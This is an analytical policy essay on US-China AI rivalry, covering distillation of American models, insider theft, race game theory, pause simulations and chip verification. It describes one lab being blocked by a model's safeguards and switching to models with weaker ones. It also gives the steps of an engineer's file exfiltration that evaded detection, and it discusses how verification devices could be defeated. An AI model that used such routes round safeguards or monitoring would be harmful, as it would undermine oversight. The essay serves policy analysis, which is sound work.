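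The ministry is right that Americans do it. The American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). But Moonshot gives that model away, so nobody needs a false identity or a stolen credit card to use it. The charge of double standards is stronger on data, since, as ChinAI points out, Anthropic itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books.

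### How much of Chinese progress comes from copying

The security agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the distillation campaigns that distillation was the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. That inference is weak, because a company can send a hundred million requests and learn little from most of them. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution who testified to a House committee in April, thinks distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April memo that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times. Chinese developers have also published their own methods, which American researchers recognise as real advances.

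Anthropic can't quantify the benefit either. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said only that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial" (Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*). In its own experiments, Anthropic got significant improvements from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. Measuring the effect directly would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, and the companies that could do this have no reason to publish the result.

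Chinese labs' behaviour suggests that they value the newest models. Anthropic found that when it released a new Claude during MiniMax's campaign to extract Claude's capabilities, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The follower in Gan's catch-up model learns from the leader in roughly this way. In that model, if the spillover from leader to follower is halved, a follower six months behind takes about three months longer to catch up with a leader that has stopped advancing.

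If the leader keeps going, the effect is larger. In the simple version of the model, a follower that could copy only half as fast would fall back until it was twelve months behind, with about four-fifths of the change in the first two years. It would then need about two years, rather than one, to catch up with a leader that stopped. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimates that closing the gaps in the chip controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Given these results, that estimate is not absurd. But distillation is only part of the spillover, and Chinese companies that lost it would presumably do more research of their own.

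### Theft by insiders and hackers

Distillation reveals what a model can do, but a rival needs documents or people to learn how its developer built the data centre, wrote the training software or made thousands of chips work together.

The best-documented AI case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. According to federal prosecutors, he began copying confidential files in May 2022. He pasted their contents into the notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which kept Google's systems from detecting the copying immediately. Over about a year he took more than a thousand files on Google's AI chips, the systems built around them and the software that coordinates them.

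During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, and wrote that he wanted to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as though he was at work. Google found the earlier uploads only around the end of 2023. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

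The case shows that an insider needs little to steal secrets, and that even a very capable company can take a long time to notice. We can't tell from it how much China gained, since his start-up never became an important developer. Prosecutions give only a minimum estimate of insider theft, because the most successful thieves don't end up in court.

Hackers may now have more reason to target AI companies. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that China had limited motives to steal AI until recently. Anthropic's Mythos Preview changed that because it is unusually good at finding software flaws and the company does not offer it to the public, so a government that wants to know what the model can do has to steal it. Companies with such models also hold lists of thousands of unrepaired flaws in other people's software, which would be worth stealing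 even without the model. Lohn adds that many AI developers are young companies with little experience of sophisticated espionage.

### Researchers and published work

China trains a large share of the world's AI researchers. Chan estimates that as many as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese in 2022. MacroPolo, a think tank's project on China, found that 28% of the top researchers at that conference worked in China, up from 11% three years earlier, while the share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%.

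China's share seems to have grown mainly because more people build their whole careers at home, not because researchers left the United States. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment followed 100 top Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still there in late 2025. Also in 2025, researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution looked up some 200 people credited on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, so the United States helped train DeepSeek's staff but was not their main source of training.

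Both governments have made it harder for skilled people to move between the two countries. Since 2020 Washington has refused visas to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support the Chinese military. In September 2025 Trump put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visa applications for workers who are abroad. Technology companies use these visas to hire skilled foreigners. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials were telling leading AI researchers and founders to avoid trips to the United States, in part for fear that they would give away secrets. But in October 2025 China introduced the K visa, which lets young foreign scientists and engineers come without a job offer.

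Washington can do better here without Beijing's agreement. Lohn recommends admitting more foreign students and making the country more welcoming to them, since the United States has a good record of keeping the people it attracts. A Chinese researcher who stays in California adds to American progress and takes nothing to a Chinese rival. Tighter visa rules may prevent some cases like Linwei Ding's, but they also leave a much larger number of talented people working for DeepSeek or Moonshot.

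American and Chinese companies learn from each other's published research, and at present the Americans may gain more. The leading American companies keep most of their methods private, while Chinese companies often publish detailed technical reports along with their weights. Chan describes DeepSeek's way of reducing the cost of processing long texts, which Z.ai has adopted, and a related design from Moonshot. Any American company can read about both. A deal that simply required each side to publish as much as the other would therefore hurt the United States more than China.

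### What an agreement could change

If both countries accepted the same ceiling on AI capability, Chinese companies would gain less from stealing American methods. A stolen method could help a company reach the ceiling sooner or more cheaply, but not pull ahead. Theft might become more tempting, however, to a government that planned to break the agreement, because its secret project would be short of chips, and a method that halves the compute needed would help as much as doubling the number of chips.

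Rules against distillation could be part of a much smaller deal, and Beijing is better placed than Washington to enforce them. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes the market that supplies the distillers. Resellers offer Chinese users access to Claude for as much as 70–90% less than the official price and accept local payment systems. They sell to professors, students and hobbyists, among others, and earn extra by selling records of the conversations to AI developers. If Anthropic closes one account, the reseller opens another. Uren expects American efforts to disrupt this trade to have little effect.

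Beijing already blocks the American services with its internet filters, and it could presumably act against resellers who advertise and take payment inside China. It has a reason to, because forwarding customers' questions to American models can expose sensitive Chinese information. Moonshot forwarded questions to Claude that included footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military sites. Anthropic thinks the customer who submitted the footage was probably connected to the Chinese army. DeepSeek forwarded internal documents about another Chinese technology company's main AI programme.

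China would still want something in return. In September its Commerce Ministry complained about the regional bans in American user agreements, and in the same statement offered "constructive and professional discussions". One possible trade would let verified Chinese customers buy access to some American models legally, while Beijing shut down the transfer stations. American companies would gain revenue and know who their customers were. But they would lose their simplest rule, which is to treat any traffic from China as suspect. Legitimate customers could also keep records of the models' answers, just as resellers can.

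Lohn says it is uncertain whether American laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage forbid this kind of distillation. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a bill that a House committee advanced in April would require the government to assess the attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them. Until Congress clarifies the law, Washington would be asking Beijing to ban something that may be legal in the United States.

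An agreement could also improve security against third parties. Safeguards that stop Claude from helping with a cyberattack do not carry over to a model that someone else trains on its answers. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable 5, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which it thought had weaker safeguards. If Zhipu then publishes the weights of the model it trains, as it often does, criminals can use those skills too. Washington would have reason to stop that even if the American lead were worth nothing.

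### What inspections and openness would give away

Any deal with limits would bring the other side's experts closer to American secrets. An inspector who checks what a data centre is running could learn how the company arranges its chips, how long training takes and which experiments it thinks are worth the money. Technical methods can reduce this exposure, but the company would still be deliberately showing a foreign government some information similar to what Linwei Ding took.

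Plan A goes much further. It would let outsiders run the same experiments as a company's own researchers and see nearly everything they see, including training code, model designs and the results that predict how a larger model will perform. The weights would stay locked away, even from the researchers, and so would customers' data. Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works for the testing organisation METR, makes the best case for this openness. Today outside evaluators have to guess which questions to ask, and companies can remove parts of the answers. With open research, scientists at rival companies could spot a dangerous practice as it happened, and nobody would need to write a perfect rule in advance.

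Openness would also end much of the contest over secrets. There would be little reason to bribe an engineer for code that anyone could read, and the two governments could let researchers travel without worrying about what they might reveal.

A deal that showed Chinese researchers how the best American models work would give up most of what the American controls protect. Planned Obsolescence concedes that the companies would lose enormously valuable intellectual property, and predicts a more limited system of outside audits instead. If the deal collapsed, Washington could stop selling chips to China again, but Chinese researchers would keep what they had learned. The United States would be left with its advantage in compute, which has so far produced a lead of only a few months, even with American methods kept secret.

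The United States might also lose some talent under a deal. Anthropic expects the best scientists to keep going wherever the frontier is. If companies in many countries could read the same research and train models up to the same limit, a graduate of Tsinghua University in Beijing would have less reason to move to San Francisco.

### The pledge of 2015

A promise not to steal is easy to make, and the two countries have tried one before. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. They set up a hotline and regular meetings between ministers, but no inspections or penalties. The pledge didn't cover spying for national security, and Lohn isn't sure whether it covered the theft of American government personnel records or the later break-ins at power and water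 systems.

The American security firm FireEye, which tracked 72 groups it linked to China, reported in June 2016 that their successful break-ins had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The United States had charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in May 2014, and Xi was reorganising the army and bringing its hackers under tighter control. FireEye thought these changes had contributed, along with public exposure and the threat of sanctions. Some of the hackers had probably become harder to detect.

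The improvement did not last. In late 2018, in the middle of the trade war, a senior NSA official said publicly that China was breaking the pledge. That December the Justice Department charged two men with a long hacking campaign against dozens of American technology companies and government agencies, and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. The pledge probably helped for a year or two, when it suited other things Xi was doing and Washington had a credible threat to back it up. That was better than nothing, but the pledge would have been a terrible basis for giving up anything permanent.

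A similar pledge on AI would have a larger loophole. The 2015 text separated commercial theft from ordinary spying, a line that is much harder to draw for a model that can both write sales emails and hack a power company. If Chinese intelligence stole the weights of Mythos Preview, Beijing could justify it as a matter of national security. American spies, for their part, would hardly want a rule against stealing a Chinese equivalent.

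A promise about distillation would be easier to check, because the victims keep the records. Anthropic can count suspicious requests by company and by week, and OpenAI and Google could do the same. If Alibaba's traffic fell from 1.6 million requests a day to almost none, Washington would know within a month, but not whether Alibaba had stopped or had started buying transcripts from a reseller. There was much the same doubt about FireEye's numbers. So the promise would also have to cover purchased transcripts, and Beijing would have to let someone inspect a few companies' training data.

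A deal would also need a penalty that Beijing believed Washington would impose. In the weeks before the 2015 summit, the Obama administration signaled that it was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. Uren notes that in June 2026 the Trump administration was due to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the trade blacklist, but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Alibaba would be easier to punish than most, because its shares trade in New York.

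## Estimate what the race itself costs

Giving up secrets or slowing down has drawbacks for the United States, but so does racing. Each country has reason to skimp on safety work, or to plan sabotage and military strikes, because the other might get ahead. Washington could give up some of its lead and still be better off if this pressure makes a disaster much more likely. If it adds little danger, the drawbacks of the stricter agreements would outweigh their benefits.

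### Why each side takes risks it would rather avoid

Developers can't use the same staff and chips to make a model safer and stronger at the same time. Safety work lowers the chance of an accident but also the chance of finishing first, so a developer's caution depends on how close it thinks its rivals are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, see the same trade-off in the building of the atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the American government to delay for more calculations and tests. The bomb team showed that ignition was improbable, but Teller and others worried until the first test. The government pressed on partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb"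 if he had known the Germans would fail.

AI companies already put this pressure on each other. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, gives examples in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had safety policies under which they might relax their safeguards if rivals did. Outside testers got a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months. Companies may have become quicker at testing, but Brundage doubts that this fully explains the change, because they kept releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found.

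Gan describes the choice between governments as a game in which two countries each decide whether to pause or to advance in secret. The payoffs are the same for both countries:

| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| Your country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Your country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

If Washington expects Beijing to pause, it gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If it expects Beijing to advance, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Washington therefore advances either way, and Beijing reasons the same way. Each gets 1.0, although each would have got 2.5 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

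Gan builds the payoffs from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one gets ahead unopposed. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. This gives:

- Both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- A secret advance: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
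- Both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- Pausing while the other advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, but the payoffs are still useful for working out which beliefs would lead a government to choose differently.

### When each country would hold back if the other did

Suppose the chance of catastrophe when one country advanced alone were 35% rather than 20%. A secret advance would then be worth 0.65 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.45, slightly less than the 2.5 from a mutual pause, so neither country would want to break a pause the other was keeping. But each would still race if it expected the other to, because waiting would now be worth only 0.45. This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, and the countries reach the better one only if each is confident the other will hold back.

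Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a simple rule for telling the two games apart. Let *A* be the value of building AGI first and *B* the value of coming second. Let *c* be the cost to both countries of the dangers that haste creates, and *x* the chance that a careful country still beats a hasty one. When both are careful, each has an even chance of winning. A country that hurries while the other is careful raises its chance to 1 − *x*, so it gains

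(½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

and pays *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, they are in a coordination game. Say that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 4, and a careful country beats a hasty one a fifth of the time. Haste then gains 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. The countries are in a dilemma if the shared danger costs them 1, and in a coordination game if it costs 2.5.

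Abraham and colleagues assume the danger is the same whether one country races or both do, so in their model a country that expects its rival to race adds no danger by joining in. Gan's figures seem more realistic. In them, a second racer doubles the risk, which makes joining a race less attractive.

In a coordination game, an agreement mainly has to convince each government that the other is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, it also has to make cheating unprofitable, which takes monitoring and a believable response to violations. Governments could move from the dilemma to the easier coordination game just by becoming more worried about the technology, even if the technology itself didn't change. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the hopeful version of this argument, that self-interest alone could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

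Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate even in a dilemma, because each can punish the other next time. But AGI arrives only once, and in the repeated version of their game, Abraham and colleagues give each round some chance of producing it, after which neither rival can punish the other. Cooperation is easier to sustain when that chance is small and when careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime. A threat to retaliate later will therefore restrain Beijing less if Chinese leaders come to expect AGI within a year or two.

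### How information about a rival can raise the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that rivals can behave less safely when they know more about each other. In its model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. A team's score is its skill minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's precautions then determine the chance that the AI works safely.

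Suppose skill can vary between teams by up to twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution. Suppose also that each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The formulas in the paper then give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams | Two teams, half as hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% |
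| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 23% |

A leading team that knows its rivals' skill is only as careful as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.8 on the scale of precautions, it takes 80% of the possible precautions, but with a lead of 0.2 it takes only 20%. In the table, the harm from close races outweighs the benefit from lopsided ones, but openness can be safer when hostility is low and skill matters little. Extra teams usually add danger too, with some exceptions when each team knows only its own skill.

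The first row no longer applies, because companies can see roughly where they stand on benchmarks. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the highest score always wins, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck. They measure how decisive a race is by how much a small advantage improves the chance of winning. A country that leads by half of what it could gain by dropping all its precautions wins 62% of the time when their decisiveness parameter is 1, and 99% when it is 10. They find that revealing each side's capability lowers the risk unless the race is highly decisive.

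An agreement to declare data centres and chips could therefore ease the race or intensify it. If a six-month lead matters little, as the political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks, counting each other's chips should calm both sides. If AI is about to speed up its own development, a small lead may be decisive, and two countries that found they were nearly level might cut their safety work further.

The size of the lead also affects the risk. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models races for risky technologies, a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarising this line of work, say that a wider gap lowers the risk when rivals are mildly hostile but raises it when they are very hostile. American officials who want to widen the lead with tighter chip controls should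 therefore consider how much hostility the controls add.

### What a pause would do to the chance of catastrophe

Gan also simulates, month by month, the danger of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. The simulation runs from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, which takes 18 months at full speed. In it, using powerful models and training stronger ones both create danger, and a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. At full speed, three-quarters of the leader's danger falls in the last three months, so an early pause gives researchers time to learn before then.

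The chance of catastrophe depends heavily on whether the danger ends when the first country finishes:

| | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Danger lasts until both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Only the leader pauses, for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | – |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2% | – |

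In the first column, a one-year mutual pause cuts the risk from 80% to 27%. The United States could get almost the same reduction by pausing alone, because China starts six months behind and would spend the year repeating work that American companies had already done. Gan assumes that this work carries no risk of catastrophe. But if the United States paused alone, it would lose its lead by the end of the year. For a pause this short, the main benefit of an agreement for Washington would be keeping that lead.

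An agreement adds safety by allowing longer pauses. The United States can't pause alone for more than 12 months without letting China overtake it. A mutual pause lowers the simulated risk of catastrophe to 7% if it lasts two years and 2% if it lasts three. If progress is slower, and the whole period takes 36 months at full speed, the best pause the United States could make alone leaves a 49% chance of catastrophe, while a 36-month mutual pause leaves 10%.

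These low figures depend on the generous assumption that whoever finishes first makes the other country's programme harmless, for example by intervening against it. That might mean disabling Chinese data centres, and the simulation doesn't count the risk of war. If China's programme instead ran to completion, the chance of catastrophe would be 99% with a race and still 79% with a 24-month mutual pause. The pause would then remove only a fifth of the risk, compared with nine-tenths in the first column.

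If both programmes run to the end, the quality of Chinese safety research matters a great deal. Gan assumes that Chinese developers learn about safety half as fast as American ones, in which case a 12-month American pause leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe. That chance would fall to 62% if they learned equally fast, and to 47% if they kept their slower pace but also adopted half of what Americans learned. Washington would lose far less by sharing safety research than by sharing the methods that make models stronger. Sharing would have to come with a slowdown, though, because in a full-speed race it lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

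The high starting point, a 75% chance of catastrophe from unrestrained development even without a foreign rival, is a judgement that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. If the starting point is 25% instead, a race between the two countries carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, so a pause can remove much less risk. The simulated 80% is also twice the 40% that Gan uses for a race in the payoffs above. With 80% in those payoffs instead, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating by racing during about the first six months of a mutual pause, so Beijing would have little reason to believe an American threat to restart.

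The simulation also shows how a well-meant American rule could backfire. A monthly ceiling on danger lowers the risk from the American programme alone, from 75% to 65%. But if China is racing, the ceiling raises the world's risk from 80% to 97%, because American companies slow down late and China catches up when models are most dangerous. A better rule would make companies move compute from serving customers to safety research until safety had a quarter of the total. That cuts the risk from 80% to 57% without slowing capability research, though it hardly helps if China's programme continues.

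### Sabotage, preventive attack and misreading

Gan's simulation leaves out the danger that a government might use force to stop a rival from winning. In their RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider two motives for such a war: to secure the advantages of AGI or to deny them to a rival.

Karl Mueller's paper in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues lists possible targets, including laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power stations, the models themselves and the people who work on them. An attacker could use missiles, hacking, sabotage, threats or assassination. Quiet sabotage may cost little and, unlike a missile strike, be hard to trace, so a threat of retaliation does less to deter it. Guarding every target is expensive, and an attacker can choose one that is left unguarded.

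In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that the United States and China would both be expected to adopt a policy of sabotage in a single-round game, although cooperation would give the highest economic growth. Repeated play makes matters worse, as does the prospect of AGI-based "wonder weapons" or a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation can become possible when Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

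Mueller points out that a motive for attack is not enough to start a war, because leaders must also decide that an attack is worth its consequences. China might not want to stop American progress. It could follow closely behind, copy what works and expect to make better use of the technology. Attacking the laboratories it was learning from would then be foolish. This is plausible, at least while China is behind, because a large share of Chinese progress seems to come from American work.

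James Fearon, in the same collection, doubts that winning would be worth so much. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons keep much stronger countries from invading. An attacker trying to disarm a major nuclear power would have to find its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. AGI would not remove these problems, and the defender could add decoys. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank IAPS, adds that if superintelligence takes months or years to develop, China will probably have time to notice and respond. That makes a decisive American victory less likely, but it gives China time to attack first.

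Fearon's argument would change Gan's game. In Gan's payoffs, strategic control is worth four times as much as survival. If it were worth only one and a half times as much, each country would do better to pause whatever the other did, so neither would need a treaty to hold back. If the other country paused, a country would get about 1.4 by pausing and 1.2 by advancing. If the other advanced, it would get 0.6 by pausing and 0.25 by advancing. Fearon concedes that AGI could help one side in a smaller war, for instance by helping China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Even if Fearon is right, leaders who believe AGI would be a decisive weapon may act on that belief.

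The more immediate danger is probably that one side will misread the other. Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other so fast that people can't stop the escalation. He thinks existing hotlines may be too slow. Sarah Kreps attributes the danger to uncertainty about what the other side can do, and compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled into crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that faster progress would be safer if each side could follow the other's. But faster progress may come with less openness, since governments tend to hide more as competition becomes fiercer.

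The incident channel and a clear rule on military AI would deal with some of these misunderstandings without affecting the American lead. The fear that a rival is about to win is harder to remove. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that great powers practice mutual restraint and reassurance instead of threatening to attack each other's AI projects. But a treaty with strict limits would also give each country a new reason to use force if it thought it had caught the other cheating.

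### Whether China is racing towards superintelligence

All these models assume that both countries want to win the same race. RAND (2026) separates the competition into five races, including the development of AGI, its military use and the adoption of AI across the economy. Many sceptics think Beijing cares most about adoption. China's lead in industrial robots fits that view, and so does Beijing's plan to use domestic AI chips mainly for running finished models.

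Beijing's decision to leave some 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong is better evidence. A government that expected superintelligence to settle the balance of power within three years would surely have let the chips in.

Chinese companies are more obviously in the race. They are within months of the best American models and have distilled Claude on a huge scale to help close the gap. Beijing has also allowed some H200 chips in for training. It may regard the frontier as one goal among several, or think it has more time than people in San Francisco do. Chinese leaders could change their minds quickly if an American model did something alarming to a Chinese bank or military network.

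If the sceptics are right, the gap between first and second place matters less to Beijing than Washington assumes, so China has less to gain from haste. Beijing would give up little by accepting a limit at the frontier, and the United States could slow down with less fear that China would use the time to get ahead. This weakens the case for racing as much as the case for an elaborate treaty. It is less reassuring if American companies keep racing, because a Chinese programme that mostly copies them would still advance as they do.

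### If the danger is small

Some people accept that China is racing but doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is zero, Gan's payoffs still form a prisoner's dilemma, with a mutual pause worth 2.8 and a race worth 2.2. The gain from cooperating falls from 1.5 to 0.6, and the remaining gain comes entirely from Gan's assumption that racing costs more than pausing. If the medicines and economic growth that a pause delayed were worth more than the money it saved, both countries would prefer the race, and the payoffs would no longer form a prisoner's dilemma.

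*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with this feature. Two reckless players earn 2 each per round, and two careful players earn 1 each. Careful play gives the higher total only when reckless players' risk of losing everything can rise above about 13%. The threshold would be different in another game, but it shows that a small danger may not justify a long pause. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% can consistently support an incident channel and oppose Plan A.

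But a government doesn't need to be sure of a high figure. If it considers Gan's two starting points equally likely, the average risk from a race is (80% + 28%) / 2 = 54%. To bring the average down to 13%, it would have to see about a 76% chance of no danger at all, with the remaining 24% split evenly between the two figures.

### Companies would still compete with each other

OpenAI would still compete with Anthropic and Google if China dropped out of the race. The corner-cutting that Brundage describes in 2025 came from this commercial rivalry. In the table from Armstrong and colleagues, a race between five teams that know each other's skill has a 67% chance of disaster, versus 42% for two teams. A deal that turned two national races into one American race would leave much of the danger in place.

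How much competition remained would depend on the type of deal. The pledges made so far don't address competition between companies. A binding limit on training would cover Anthropic and OpenAI as well as DeepSeek, and no company could gain by ignoring it unless its government let it.

Washington could regulate its own companies without Beijing's agreement, but the race with China limits how much it can restrain them. In Gan's simulation, American companies that coordinated and had no foreign rival would put only 0.06% of their compute into capability research, which would lower the chance of a catastrophe to 6%. If China were racing, the same restraint would let China overtake them in less than 14 months. The smallest share that would keep them ahead is just under 1%. At that share, with safety spending unchanged, the chance of catastrophe is 72%, and most of that risk comes from the Chinese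 programme.

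## Check whether compliance could be verified

A mutual pause lowers the risk only if both countries keep to it. Washington would need to discover Chinese cheating early enough to respond, and Beijing would need the same assurance about American companies. Some agreements would need hardly any checking, but verifying a limit on training would depend partly on devices that engineers are still testing on a few racks of servers.

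### What Washington would need to know

Inspectors would have to find the chips that already exist, make sure that new ones go only to monitored sites, and check what the monitored chips are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the problem this way and expect the search for existing chips to fail first. If dangerous models come to need less compute, smaller sites will matter, and those are the hardest to find. Under a ban on research, inspectors would also have to check whether people are continuing the work with too few chips for anyone to notice.

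Nearly every verification proposal starts with chips because the other ingredients of AI are easy to hide. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas compute is physical, measurable and mostly held by a few companies.

### Finding the chips

Satellites can find the biggest sites, mainly because data centres need distinctive cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite images reliably reveal a facility that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Some proposals would have governments declare gigawatt sites, which are a hundred times larger. Measuring electricity use also helps find large sites, but a small data centre looks much like any other commercial building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with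 Satellite Imagery* recommends images as an independent check on building permits and company statements.

Sales records cover more chips but are less useful for locating them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. That leaves about 3.4 million, or 17%, with smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI had located 15% of all the chips, though it looked only for very large data centres. Governments that could demand customer lists would be able to trace more chips.

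Compliance is harder to verify when chips are smuggled. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents diverted to China by the end of 2025. Indictments and news reports account for nearly 300,000 of those, so most of the smuggled compute has probably left no public trace.

New chips are easier to follow. Inspectors could track each one from the foundry through packaging to the data centre, and only a handful of firms make the memory and the most advanced chipmaking machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think this tracking would work today, and that governments could halt production if it failed. They also think a secret factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to be feasible in the next few years. In China, though, inspectors would need access to SMIC, CXMT and the newer plants.

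### Plan A's 98.5%

Plan A estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten explains that most are in data centres the size of small cities, and that customer records from firms such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to most of the others. Kokotajlo similarly estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, according to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

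Plan A assumes that China would put the remaining 1.5% into the most dangerous military AI it could build. The open projects should finish first, because a secret one with so little compute would need more than a decade. The secret project's staff could read all the research that Plan A requires companies to publish, so their main constraint would be a shortage of chips.

The 98.5% figure looks optimistic for China. If smuggled chips make up a third of Chinese compute, inspectors would have to find about 95% of them to reach 98.5%, even if they found all the rest. Plan A's offer of cash and amnesty would bring some of the smuggled chips in, but a government that wanted a secret reserve would surely start with chips nobody had recorded. But hiding chips on a large scale is awkward. At today's numbers, 1.5% of the world's chips is about 300,000. Keeping that many H100s in sites too small for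 satellites to spot reliably would take at least 30 buildings, each with its own staff and power supply.

### Checking what the chips are doing

The same chips can train a new model or run a finished one for customers. Inspectors would therefore need to know what a data centre was computing, preferably without seeing the model or the customers' data.

One method uses network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design for this in which the data centre commits to a record of its work before anyone knows which parts the inspectors will check. The inspectors then pick random samples and rerun them on computers with no outside connection. If 1% of the records were false, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one false record, though the inspectors would still have to recognise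 it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two other technical methods. Power meters and similar sensors could show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing a site did. Security features inside the chips could log the chips' activity. These logs could eventually be the most precise evidence, but each government would have to trust chips that the other country's companies designed.

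A cruder option may be ready sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a big model together. Inspectors would have to check and monitor the wiring, but they wouldn't need to see any code.

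Work on the more ambitious devices has reached the pilot stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) describes the firm's own trial of network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing devices on H100 servers while a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes the results. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists open questions, including whether the optical signal would need amplifying after a tap splits it and whether manufacturers could make enough taps to handle the traffic. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

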